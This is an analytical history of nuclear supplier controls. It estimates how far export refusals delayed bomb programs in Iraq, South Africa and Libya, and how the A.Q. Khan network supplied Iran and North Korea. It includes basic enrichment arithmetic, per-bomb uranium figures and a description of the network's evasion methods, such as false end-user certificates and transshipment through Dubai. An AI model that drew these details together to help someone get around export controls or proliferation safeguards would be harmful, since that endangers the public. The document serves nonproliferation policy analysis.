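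The war did more to prevent a bomb than any other cause. Management problems and supplier controls had delayed the program, but in January 1991 it still had money, several thousand staff and a growing stock of equipment. The bombing stopped almost all of its work, but missed the centrifuge research site at Rashdiya and the planned factory at Al Furat because coalition planners did not know about them. Inspectors had to find what was left.

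### Trade restrictions and inspections after the invasion

The UN imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990. It covered far more than nuclear goods and worked much better than the controls of the 1980s. It kept out the last machine tools for the centrifuge factory and fixtures for tools that Iraq already had. Before the invasion of Kuwait, a late German licence had delayed Iraq's rotor-making machine by months. Under the embargo, Iraq tried to bring the machine in through Singapore, but Jordan stopped it and it never arrived. The crash program needed about 50 centrifuges, but only about 20 of Iraq's 50 rotors were good enough. By January 1991, Iraq's own workshops had failed to make the missing parts.

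After the war, inspectors destroyed or removed buildings, equipment and materials that Iraq already had, which trade restrictions could not do. Iraq at first denied having a weapons program and moved equipment around to hide it. The IAEA did most of the destruction by the end of 1992. It blew up more than 50,000 square metres of buildings and destroyed or disabled about 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tonnes of special alloys. By February 1994 it had also removed the reactor fuel that the crash program had meant to use. Import restrictions made these losses hard to replace. The UN and the IAEA also set up a system to monitor Iraq's imports. In the year from October 1996, they received notice of about 50 sales, none involving equipment listed in the main nuclear annex of the IAEA's monitoring plan.

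Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 but the sanctions remained, so the years that followed come closest to separating the effects of sanctions from those of inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the program after 1991 and found that Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily declined. In 1993 the CIA had estimated that Iraq could make enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if both sanctions and inspections ended.

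Iraq's restraint after 1998 does not prove that blocking imports alone would have stopped its program. Inspectors had already destroyed the plants, so Iraq would have had to start almost from nothing. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam cared most about ending the sanctions, which gave him a reason not to be caught rebuilding. The sanctions may therefore have discouraged a new program as much as they physically prevented one.

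### The delay due to supplier controls alone

Iraq never built a bomb, so the delay caused by supplier controls is the difference between two hypothetical dates for its first bomb, one under the controls as they stood in early 1990 and one with unrestricted supply. Both dates leave out the Kuwait war and the embargo. Albright estimated the first date as 1995, which leaves the second to be estimated.

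Suppliers' refusal to provide low-enriched uranium probably mattered most, because feeding it into Tarmiya's separators would have sped up production. A 1987 Iraqi study estimated that the plant would make its first 15 kilograms in about 24 months with 1.7 tonnes of this uranium, and in about 40 months without it. Albright's later best-case dates, which allow for Tarmiya's known delays, put the difference at between one and two years. The centrifuge refusals delayed Iraq by months, but those months don't add to the total because Iraq could have worked on both methods at once.

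| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design ready | 1992 | 1992 |
| Enriched uranium for one bomb, with controls | 1995 | 1995 |
| Enriched uranium for one bomb, free supply | 1995 | 1993 |
| Delay to the first bomb | none | 2 years |

The design date follows from Iraq's statement that this work was about a year behind its 1991 schedule. In the low estimate, better feed would not have helped because the separators were working badly. Iraq already had 1.77 tonnes of low-enriched uranium from Italy. This uranium was under inspection, but Iraq could have seized it once Tarmiya was ready, as it later planned to do with its reactor fuel.

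If Hymans is right about the program, the upper figure should be higher. If Tarmiya had made only 3 kilograms a year from natural uranium, its first 15 kilograms would have taken five years. According to the 1987 study, low-enriched feed would roughly double the plant's output. That would have cut the wait to a little over two years, so the lack of that feed would have caused a delay of nearly three years.

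The estimate leaves out the gas-graphite reactor that France would not sell in the 1970s. With unrestricted supply, Iraq might have had plutonium during the 1980s, a decade or more before it could have enriched uranium itself. But Israel bombed a reactor that was much worse at making plutonium, so it would have had a stronger reason to bomb the gas-graphite one.

Supplier controls alone would therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb by zero to two years, or possibly three if the plant had kept running badly. The lower half of the range is more likely because Iraq had the Italian uranium and its separators needed repair more than better feed.

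## South Africa: bombs from a home-built enrichment plant

South Africa lost its main nuclear supplier, the United States, in the mid-1970s and had a bomb by the end of 1979. Iraq, which could buy much of what it wanted, still had none by 1991. South Africa enriched the uranium in a plant of its own design, built six bombs in all, and began taking them apart in 1990, after the fighting on its borders had ended. Its history helps show whether refusing to sell slows a technically capable country or pushes it to build for itself.

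### Uranium, engineers and an American reactor

South Africa's gold ores contain uranium, which the United States and Britain agreed in 1950 to buy for their own weapons. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) counts 19 uranium mines and 12 extraction plants by 1955. Under a 1957 agreement, the United States trained South African scientists and supplied a research reactor, SAFARI-1, which started up in 1965 under IAEA inspection. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) quotes A.J.A. Roux, the program's founder, who in 1976 credited its progress "in large measure" to American training and assistance.

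South African scientists also worked on plutonium. They built a small test reactor with American uranium and heavy water, as a step towards a larger one. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) reports that they gave up this type of reactor in 1969 because it could not compete with ordinary power reactors and was taking resources from enrichment. No supplier had refused them anything, so controls did not cause the switch to uranium.

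### A centrifuge with a fixed wall

In the South African enrichment process, compressors force uranium gas mixed with hydrogen through holes in the side of a small tube. The gas spirals towards the ends, and the spinning pushes the heavier molecules outwards, as in a centrifuge, but the tube stays still. At each end the lighter gas, which is richer in uranium-235, leaves through the middle and the heavier gas leaves at the side. The process has no rotor to crash, as rotors did in Pakistan, but the compressors have to keep pushing gas through every stage.

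Cochran puts the gain per stage at 2.7 percent or slightly more. Reaching weapons grade therefore takes about 280 stages if the whole gain carries forward (ln 1,900 / ln 1.027), or about 570 if only half does. That is far fewer stages than a diffusion plant needs, but many more than an early centrifuge plant needs.

According to Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, the government approved a pilot plant after encouraging laboratory results in 1969. Prime Minister John Vorster announced the enrichment process to parliament on 20 July 1970 and stressed its peaceful use. Construction began in 1971 at Valindaba, near Pretoria.

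Accounts differ on how much of the enrichment process was South African. The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy* says West Germany supplied the key technology in the early 1970s. According to ISIS, the South Africans knew a similar German process from published sources, but their tubes were different and the plant succeeded mainly through years of trial and error by their own engineers. The dates favour the ISIS account, since South Africa had used the process to enrich uranium in the laboratory by the end of 1967.

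Some of the equipment, however, was imported. Roux said that 90 percent of the plant was South African and that the rest came "through normal channels". Spector (1985) writes in *The New Nuclear Nations* that South Africa obtained equipment for the plant from the United States and other Western suppliers between 1970 and 1975. Few controls restricted these sales, because the first trigger list dates from September 1974, when the plant was nearly complete.

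### Refusing fuel for two reactors

Refusals to supply reactor fuel angered South African officials most. In 1975 the Ford administration, under pressure from Congress, stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI-1 reactor (Stumpf dates the refusal to 1976). Washington also kept South Africa's advance payment until 1981. By 1977 the operators had cut the reactor's power from 20 megawatts to 5 to save fuel. South Africa then used the pilot plant to make its own fuel, enriched to 45 percent. The American refusal gave the government a civilian use for highly enriched uranium from a plant it kept closed to inspectors.

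The second dispute was over Koeberg, a French-built power station near Cape Town. Under a 1974 contract, the US Department of Energy was to enrich South African uranium for the station's two reactors. In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and the US government applied it to existing contracts. Washington refused to let uranium it had already enriched go to France to be made into fuel, but still charged for the enrichment. South Africa sold the uranium in a depressed market after 1984 and officially put its loss at 57 million rand, about $30 million.

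Koeberg still got its fuel. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed that France could make it from uranium bought outside the United States. According to Cochran, South Africa bought 130 tonnes from Belgium and 130 from Switzerland, enough for the first loading of both reactors and almost five annual refuellings. The first reactor started up in July 1984.

Pabian says that the refusal forced South Africa to build a second, larger enrichment plant and a fuel factory. This is doubtful for the enrichment plant, because Roux had announced a commercial one in 1975, three years before the American act, and intended to export most of its output. The second plant delivered its first product in 1988 and closed in 1995 because its costs were too high.

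### A bomb waiting for its uranium

The South African bomb was a gun-type device, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The design is simple, but each bomb used about 55 kilograms of uranium, more than twice what an efficient weapon needs. The designers tested a scale model in May 1974 and a full-size model with natural uranium in 1976.

| Year | The program | Refusals and pressure |
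|---|---|---|
| 1971 | work starts on the pilot plant and on "peaceful" nuclear explosives | |
| 1974 | Vorster approves a nuclear explosive and a test site; first stages of the plant run | first trigger list |
| 1975 | | United States stops SAFARI-1 fuel |
| 1977 | whole plant runs from March; a device is ready by mid-year, without its uranium | great powers force South Africa to abandon its test site; UN arms embargo |
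| 1978 | first highly enriched uranium, in January; government approves a deterrent strategy in April | United States blocks Koeberg fuel |
| 1979 | first device gets its uranium in November | |

Officials disagree about when this became a weapons program. President F.W. de Klerk, who disclosed it in 1993, dated the decision to 1974, while Stumpf says the aim was peaceful until about 1977. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that gives 1973. Hymans's figure of five years runs from 1974 to 1979, but the total is about ten years if the count starts with the approval of the pilot plant.

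The whole plant began running in March 1977, but the operators could not withdraw highly enriched uranium until January 1978, because enrichment builds up slowly from one end of such a plant to the other. The first batches were small and only about 80 percent enriched. Cochran thinks South Africa had enough for a bomb by the end of 1978. Stumpf and ISIS both say late 1979, which is more credible because Stumpf had access to the program's records.

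In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen inside the plant, shutting it down. The plant restarted eight months later, in April 1980, but enrichment had to build up again, and no highly enriched uranium came out until July 1981, 23 months after the accident. The accident did not delay the first bomb, which received its uranium in November 1979, but it delayed the next ones. Armscor, the state arms company, completed the first bomb at its new factory in 1982 and built fewer than one a year after that.

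The plant closed on 1 February 1990. De Klerk gave the written order to dismantle the six bombs on 26 February, dismantling began in July, and the last of the uranium had been returned to the Atomic Energy Corporation by September 1991.

### What the refusals cost

Any delay to the first bomb must have come from enrichment, because the device was ready more than two years before its uranium. The fuel refusals did not block anything the bomb needed. SAFARI-1 at full power used about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, so even uninterrupted American deliveries would have taken four years to supply the 44 kilograms in the first bomb. South Africa would also have had to divert the fuel while it was under inspection.

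The best-documented refusal that affected the pilot plant involved compressor seals. It is hard to keep gas from leaking where the rotating shaft enters each compressor. ISIS reports that South Africa could not get suitable seals abroad and eventually solved the problem itself. It does not say when, but the engineers must have had working seals by March 1977, when the whole plant was running. The first stages had started at the end of 1974. Counting all 27 months in between as delay from refused parts gives the highest possible estimate.

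| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Device ready, without its uranium | mid-1977 | mid-1977 |
| Uranium for one bomb, as it happened | November 1979 | November 1979 |
| Uranium for one bomb, free supply | November 1979 | August 1977 |
| Delay to the first bomb | none | just over 2 years |

The high estimate is implausible because engineers bring such a plant into operation section by section even when they have every part. If refusals caused as much as half of the interval, the delay was about a year. A range of zero to one year seems reasonable, with two years as the upper limit.

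The range assumes that South Africa would have built the same plant with or without supplier controls. If someone had sold it a complete centrifuge plant around 1970, the bomb might have come several years earlier, but the countries with centrifuges had agreed a decade before to keep them secret. Pabian thinks the controls of the 1990s would probably have "significantly hampered" the program by limiting its access to bomb material if suppliers had strictly applied them before construction began.

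After 1979 the refusals affected the size and quality of the arsenal. Cochran estimates that the pilot plant used about 13,500 of its 149,000 separative work units (SWU) to make fuel for SAFARI-1 and test fuel for Koeberg. That much enrichment could have produced about 85 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one and a half South African bombs.

The weapons workshops used simple machines, partly because Western intelligence agencies watched sales of controlled ones. Technicians learned to make three-dimensional parts on a tool designed for two-dimensional shapes. Armscor staff told Pabian that less efficient equipment sometimes slowed the work, and that they struggled to get spare parts for smuggled items. Armscor did not complete a bomb that met all its standards until August 1987. ISIS attributes the delay to strict specifications and to secrecy, which forced the staff to make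 many items themselves.

Pabian also suggests that American refusals to sell hot isostatic presses, which can shape high explosives, may have kept South Africa from building an implosion bomb. Such a bomb squeezes its core with explosives and needs much less uranium than a gun-type bomb. ISIS reports one estimate that the uranium in seven gun-type bombs would have made 14 implosion bombs. But an Armscor official said that a decision to build implosion bombs was still ten years away when the program ended, so the refusals probably made little difference. The government had also approved a limit of seven bombs in 1979 and confirmed it in 1985, which weakens the Office of Technology Assessment's suggestion that South Africa would have built dozens without controls.

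The whole weapons program cost less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, according to Stumpf. That is a fraction of what Iraq spent. The loss on the Koeberg uranium equaled about a twelfth of the South African program's cost, ignoring inflation.

### Whether denial backfired

Some scholars argue that refusing to supply a country can make proliferation worse. Daniel Salisbury's chapter in *Atomic Backfires*, a volume edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics, covers the underappreciated costs and unintended consequences of supply-side measures such as supplier controls. Applied to South Africa, the argument is that a country that loses its supplies has less reason to accept the supplier's conditions and more reason to build its own plants, which leaves the supplier with nothing to withhold.

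Stumpf believes that the United States reached this point when it cut off fuel for both reactors and imposed financial penalties. Both reactors were under IAEA inspection, so the refusals affected the part of the program that was following the rules. Pabian adds that in 1978 South Africa decided to make all its own reactor fuel and expand its weapons program, largely in response to its isolation. He contrasts this with Taiwan, where the United States prevented a bomb with an implied threat to cut off fuel or arms. Such a threat works only if the supplies have not already been cut off.

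*I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on the pressure on South Africa, takes its title from Andre Buys, who later chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy. After the great powers forced the country to abandon its test site in 1977, Buys thought it had to either end the program or build weapons: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid whether or not they gave up the bomb, so they saw little to gain by doing so. This is good evidence that pressure made them more determined, but Buys was talking about the test site and the threat of general sanctions. The fuel refusals may have mattered much less.

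The dates also limit how much the fuel refusals can explain. Vorster approved a nuclear explosive in 1974, before the United States had refused any fuel. The defence minister, P.W. Botha, asked for guidelines on producing nuclear weapons in July 1977, eight months before the act that blocked Koeberg's fuel. Cuban troops had been in Angola for about two years when he asked, which gave the government a military motive. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers and found partial support for security, bureaucratic politics and international pressure as explanations.

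The reply to the backfire argument is that self-reliance is usually slower and more expensive, even for a more determined country. The Reagan administration made both points when it told Congress that excluding South Africa from trade in arms and oil had spurred the country to develop its own capabilities, at much greater economic and social cost.

Greater resolve probably did little to make up for the delay to the first bomb. By 1975 the pilot plant was already under construction and work on the bomb's design was further along, so more resolve could not have produced the uranium much sooner. It may have influenced the later decision to build an arsenal rather than a single device.

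Restoring supply did not stop production either. In May 1981, as part of the settlement over Koeberg's fuel, Foreign Minister Pik Botha promised President Reagan that South Africa would not test a bomb without consulting the United States. Two months later the pilot plant resumed producing highly enriched uranium.

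## Libya and the A.Q. Khan network: buying what the controls withheld

Libya tried for more than twenty years to buy a nuclear weapons program like the one South Africa had built for itself. From 1984 it dealt on and off with A.Q. Khan, whose network eventually sold it centrifuges, a machine shop and most of the drawings for a nuclear weapon, but Libya never enriched any uranium. Its program is the best test of whether a black market can defeat supplier controls, because the sellers were willing, Libya had money, and inspectors later saw almost everything it had received.

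### How an import network began to export

In the 1970s Khan assembled a group of businessmen, workshops and shipping agents to supply Pakistan's enrichment plant. The plant later replaced its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the faster P-2, whose rotor is made of a very strong steel. This left Khan with surplus P-1 parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that he also began buying more P-2 parts than Pakistan needed and exporting them through many of the channels he had used for imports.

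Iran became the Khan network's first major customer in 1987, and Libya and North Korea followed. Khan's middlemen also approached Iraq, Egypt and Syria, which reportedly bought nothing. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, think Khan was motivated by money, more business for his partners, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls.

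Libya's main order was for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each has about a hundred different components, so the network needed roughly a million parts. It decided to make them outside Pakistan and spread the work over several countries.

| Place | Contribution to the Libyan order | Why nobody stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | a company called SCOPE made fixed aluminium parts, about 15 percent of all components | outside the NSG, with weak export controls |
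| Turkey | workshops assembled motors, power supplies and magnets from parts made in Europe and elsewhere | an NSG member that enforced its rules poorly |
| South Africa | a company called Tradefin made equipment for feeding uranium gas in and out | an NSG member that enforced its rules poorly |
| Spain and Italy | source or transit point for most of the machine tools and furnaces | much of the equipment was not necessarily on the dual-use list |
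| Dubai | repackaging and onward shipment | a free zone with few meaningful controls |

A workshop typically imported metal or subcomponents, made its part and sent it to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, a document used to show an exporting government who will use the goods. Agents there repacked the part for Libya. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised much of this and handled the money. According to the Taipei Times (2008), Malaysian police said he used false assurances to get SCOPE's agreement in 2001. Their investigation cleared the company, which later closed. Tradefin's Johan Meyer, by contrast, admitted to South African prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant.

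Turkey's and South Africa's membership of the NSG made it easier for the network to operate there, because other members shipped goods to companies in both countries with hardly any check on what happened to them next. The catch-all rule, which might have stopped unlisted machine tools, came only after the network was exposed.

Lists of controlled goods also do little to stop the transfer of expertise. A Swiss family gave Libya's centrifuge program technical data and training, help that *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, a paper on the affair, calls "all but invisible". Pakistan's own export rules didn't stop Khan either. Its 2000 regulations automatically exempted agencies under the defence ministry, but Lin, in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, finds no sign that Khan needed the exemption, because the government hardly supervised him.

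Libya paid the network at least $100 million, according to American officials cited in Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004). That is five times what Kemp thinks a country might spend to build its own basic centrifuge plant. The sum also covered a workshop and weapon drawings, but Libya still paid a great deal for a plant it never got.

### Libya's attempts before 1997

Libya had plenty of uranium. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger, containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium. The amount of natural uranium needed for each kilogram of product depends on the uranium-235 share in the product, the natural uranium and the waste:

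feed per kilogram = (93 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 226 kilograms

A 25-kilogram bomb core therefore takes about 5.6 tonnes, and Libya had enough for about 280.

Libya had much less success in buying plants to process its uranium. The fullest account is the IAEA's final report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, which began operating in 1981, and discussed selling Libya two power reactors, but they never reached an agreement. A Belgian entity sold Libya the basic design of a conversion plant that Libya never built. In the late 1980s Libya also obtained very detailed but incomplete designs for a small reprocessing plant based on German technology. A European government had issued no licence to export such designs, and the engineers who drew them knew the work was secret but not who the customer was. The plant would have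 recovered about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, but Libya never received equipment for it, and the project stopped at the end of the decade.

Libya began working on centrifuges in the early 1980s with the help of a European expert. When he left in 1992, the program still had no working machine, because one experienced foreigner could not make up for the lack of a competent local team. Iraq, by contrast, was testing a centrifuge about two years after German engineers started helping.

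Khan made his first offer in January 1984, describing the technology, what it would take to run it, and the price of his help. The Libyans turned him down because they decided they lacked the people for it. They renewed contact in 1989 and reached an agreement in January 1991, which brought them some drawings and components but no complete centrifuges. Officials later complained that the information wasn't worth what Libya had paid.

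In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya over the bombing of two airliners. Libya says this was the main reason the 1991 deal collapsed. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and took delivery of some of it, so the embargo on Libya helped to supply Iran.

Libya left these early contacts out of the history it first gave inspectors. The IAEA learned of them from members of the network, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. The IAEA calls Libya's revised account "not inconsistent" with its own evidence, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement. The dates before 1995 are therefore less certain than the later ones.

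### What Libya received

In 1995 Libya decided to revive the program and went back to Khan. Deliveries began in 1997.

| Item | What Libya ordered | What it had by December 2003 | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines and parts for 200 more | the 20 machines and most of the parts | tested single machines |
| P-2 centrifuges | 10,000, after two samples | the samples and many parts, but no rotors | left the parts in their boxes |
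| Uranium gas | 20 tonnes | about 2 tonnes | stored it |
| Conversion plant | a plant that could also make uranium gas | a plant without the step that makes the gas | tested it without uranium |
| Centrifuge workshop | a plant for making centrifuge parts | most of the equipment | left it in its boxes |
| Weapon design | unknown | documents with nearly all the drawings | nothing, by its own account |

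Libya began installing small cascades, linked groups of centrifuges, in late 2000. It planned three, with 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had not completed even the smallest by April 2002, when it moved the equipment to another site for secrecy. The IAEA dates the first successful test of a single P-1 centrifuge to October 2000, although its earlier report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), mentioned only two successful high-speed tests, both in 2002. Running perfectly at 2.3 SWU a year each, all 92 machines would have needed about 24 years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

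The P-2 plant was a far more serious project. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, calculate that 10,000 machines would have produced about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for ten bombs. Large numbers of parts arrived from December 2002. But Libya received no rotors or bellows under this order, and Tradefin had tried and failed to make the rotors in South Africa. One of the two sample machines from Pakistan lacked the coating that protects it from the corrosive gas.

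Even with rotors, the enrichment plant would have had almost no uranium to enrich. One bomb takes about 8.3 tonnes of uranium gas, so the planned plant would have needed about 83 tonnes a year to make ten. Libya had 2 tonnes, about a quarter of what it needed for one bomb. It had ordered a conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1984, but the company did not deliver the part that makes the gas. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked their government for equipment to make 15 to 30 tonnes a year, at most about a third of what the planned enrichment plant needed, but the government never bought it.

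The weapon documents reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002. They describe an implosion bomb, include 95 to 97 percent of its drawings, and seem to come from a Chinese warhead tested on a missile in 1966. That warhead weighed about 500 kilograms and was too large for Libya's missiles. Some pages are handwritten notes, probably taken by Pakistanis working for Khan, from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The documents support reports that China gave Pakistan a warhead design in the early 1980s.

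Albright and Hinderstein think the drawings were precise enough for Libya to make most of the parts and be confident they would work. The IAEA, which inspected Libya's workshops, institutes and universities, concluded in 2008 that the country could not design or manufacture weapon components. The IAEA's judgement is more convincing for Libya because it rests on a survey of what Libyans could make. The documents would have been much more useful to a country with better workshops.

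### Why Libya could not use what it bought

Machines and drawings convey little of their makers' tacit knowledge. Montgomery notes that Khan's original plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and lacked the designers' reasons for choosing certain materials or dimensions. A buyer who does not know why a part has to be a certain size can't tell which errors matter. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how."

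Through the network, Libyans studied welding, gas handling, quality control, power systems and computerised machining in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. According to Libya, none of this training included practical work on assembling or running a centrifuge. Learning to weld does not teach someone how to balance a rotor or work out why it crashed. The network also promised technical help once the plant was under construction, but the program ended before Libya could use it.

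Poor organisation made the lack of skill worse. The conversion plant came without instructions for assembly or operation, and its modules sat in storage around Tripoli until 1998. Libya repeatedly changed which government bodies were responsible for the program and blamed those changes for the loss of its records. The body in charge of the nuclear program had no dealings with the missile organisation, whose engineers might have been useful. Libya says it did not assess whether the weapon documents were genuine, which the IAEA called surprising given the effort going into enrichment.

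Kemp told MIT News that Libya seems to have been limited by its "internal political, bureaucratic, and cultural institutions". The inspectors' findings fit this explanation well, and also fit Hymans's view of how badly governed states run bomb projects. Libya also may not have been trying very hard. Montgomery cites the suggestion that the program was partly a bargaining chip, which might explain why so many boxes stayed closed. But Libya would hardly have needed 10,000 centrifuges just to have something to trade, and it has admitted that it was seeking nuclear weapons.

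### The seizure of the BBC China

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the early 1990s they suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge program, but they did little about it. Albright and Hinderstein blame other American priorities, incomplete intelligence, and Pakistani governments that denied everything. American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000, and in early 2003 the United States and Britain decided to shut it down.

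They chose a shipment of parts that SCOPE had made in Malaysia. The parts travelled through Dubai and then towards Libya on the BBC China, a German-owned ship. American, British, German and Italian authorities had the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. On 4 October 2003, officials there opened five containers and found about 25,000 centrifuge parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

The seized parts were only about 2.5 percent of the million Libya needed. The searchers missed a container of P-2 parts on the same ship, and that container reached Libya in March 2004. But the seizure gave Washington and London direct evidence of a secret enrichment program and of who was supplying it.

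On 10 November, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), CIA and MI6 officers asked the Malaysian police for help against the network. On 19 December, after secret negotiations with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program. The United States shipped out the centrifuges and related equipment between January and March 2004. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had resisted acting against Khan, a national hero, but Secretary of State Colin Powell told him that Washington was about to publish what it knew. Pakistan arrested Khan in February. He confessed on television to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and was pardoned and placed under house arrest.

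Shutting down the network did not recover everything it had sold. The IAEA found that much of the network's information on centrifuges and weapon design was stored electronically, which made it easy to copy and hide. Some weapon documents held by network members were more up to date than a related document inspectors had found in Iran.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran had more engineers than Libya. Unlike Libya, it modified the centrifuge design it got from Khan's network and learned to build the machines. It started its centrifuge program in 1985 and received drawings and sample parts in about 1987. In 1994 and 1995 the network sold it more drawings and parts for 500 P-1 machines, which could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Iran spent 1985 to 1997 trying to get a centrifuge to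 work, and 1997 to 2002 building and testing machines. It then began installing them in a plant at Natanz.

Analysts disagree about how much time the network saved Iran. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have enriched uranium with centrifuges without it, since the drawings let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Montgomery argues almost the opposite. Khan sold Iran a machine with a long, jointed rotor, and Iran took about ten years to get it working, compared with Kemp's two-year average for short-rotor machines developed without help. Because the network's customers all bought similar parts, intelligence agencies also learned what to look for. The similarity later helped the saboteurs who attacked Iran's plant with the Stuxnet computer virus.

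Montgomery is right that Khan's machine was a poor choice for a beginner. But Iran in the late 1980s, during or just after its war with Iraq, might not have chosen the simple machine, or might have taken much longer than two years to develop it.

Khan saved Iran roughly six years at most. Pakistan needed that long to turn stolen drawings into a working long-rotor centrifuge, and Khan could sell Iran the results of that work. At the other extreme, Iran would have been better off without him. Two to four years seems a fair estimate of the time he saved Iran in producing enriched uranium, though the evidence for it is thin.

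Khan's laboratory helped North Korea as part of a trade. Braun and Chyba (2004) report in *Proliferation Rings* that North Korea supplied plans for its Nodong missile to Pakistan, which tested its own version in April 1998. That year, the laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and components. Khan told investigators that he also shipped a few assembled machines and a shopping list for thousands more.

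North Korea chose the better P-2 design and made the parts itself, probably by 2009, so it depended on the network for much less than Libya did. Khan saved it no time on its first bomb, which used plutonium. He may have saved it up to six years on enrichment, by the same reasoning as for Iran. That mattered more for the size of its arsenal than for the date of its first bomb.

Braun and Chyba warned in 2004 that trade between developing countries could cut the time and cost of building a bomb and eventually make export controls irrelevant. North Korea's barter with Pakistan supports that warning. Libya's order supports it less, because the network still needed European machine tools and subcomponents, and its suppliers could not make the part that required the best steel and most skill. Wealthy exporting countries could still have obstructed the network by enforcing their export controls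 in places like Dubai, Turkey and South Africa.

### Controls or incapacity

Almost twenty years passed between Khan's first offer in January 1984 and Libya's announcement in December 2003. Those years can be divided into periods by what was delaying the program.

| Period | Length | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to January 1991 | 7 years | Libya lacked staff, then negotiated |
| January 1991 to June 1997 | about 6½ years | UN embargo, and Libyan doubts about the purchase |
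| June 1997 to December 2002 | 5½ years | Libya could not complete a cascade with the machines it had |
| December 2002 to December 2003 | 1 year | the network delivered P-2 parts without rotors |

For at least twelve and a half of those years, the main obstacle was Libya's own lack of staff and skill. Libya turned down a willing seller in 1984, and from 1997 it had twenty complete machines but could not link nine of them together.

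Supplier controls probably contributed to the lack of rotors. If the network could have ordered them from an experienced European firm, it would not have had to rely on a South African workshop that couldn't make them. The controls delayed Libya by a year at most, and possibly not at all, since it also had no uranium gas to put through the centrifuges. The embargo delayed it by up to six and a half years, but like the embargo on Iraq, it was a general sanction and does not count as a supplier control. Together, all outside restrictions delayed Libya by between zero and about seven and a half years.

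The network ultimately saved Libya no time, because Libya gave up its program before enriching any uranium. Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that Libya could have assembled the P-2 plant in four or five years, by around 2008, if it had carried on undetected. This looks optimistic for a program that had no rotors, no supply of uranium gas and nobody who had run a cascade. But Libya's own efforts had produced no working centrifuge in a decade, so even a plant finished well after 2008 would have been a large gain.

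All these figures treat Libya's lack of skill as separate from supplier controls, which is only partly right, because suppliers can withhold people as well as parts. With free supply, a European company could have built Libya an enrichment plant in the 1980s and kept its engineers there until it worked. In 1960 Union Carbide estimated that a non-industrial country with an advanced country's help would need eight years to build a bomb. On that estimate, counting from 1982, soon after Libya began its centrifuge work, Libya would have had a bomb in 1990, about eighteen years before even the optimistic date for the network's plant. That gap depends on a sale that no government would have allowed, but it suggests that refusing to send engineers held Libya back far more than refusing to send parts, which Khan could replace.

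## What governments did with the time

In each of the four countries, supplier controls alone probably delayed the first bomb by three years at most, and perhaps not at all. Embargoes and the buyers' own failings often delayed the programs longer. Governments that wanted to prevent a bomb therefore had some time to act, though they seldom knew how much. They could punish the buyer, bargain with it, remove its reasons for wanting a weapon, or fix the rules it was evading. For most of the 1980s the United States did little of this in Pakistan, because it needed Pakistan's help in the war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

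### Pakistan and the Afghan war

A 1976 American law, the Symington amendment, barred aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without opening all their nuclear sites to inspectors. The Carter administration applied it to Pakistan in April 1979. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, administration officials all agreed that ending aid would complicate the American position around the Persian Gulf and would not help prevent proliferation.

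By June the State Department thought its efforts had "reached a dead end", according to documents the Wilson Center released. It ruled out an embargo and proposed a regional bargain in which Pakistan would not test a device, India would promise not to build weapons, and China would reassure India. To get this, Washington would have to sell India nuclear fuel and lift the new sanctions on Pakistan. American officials were therefore considering easing the pressure six months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

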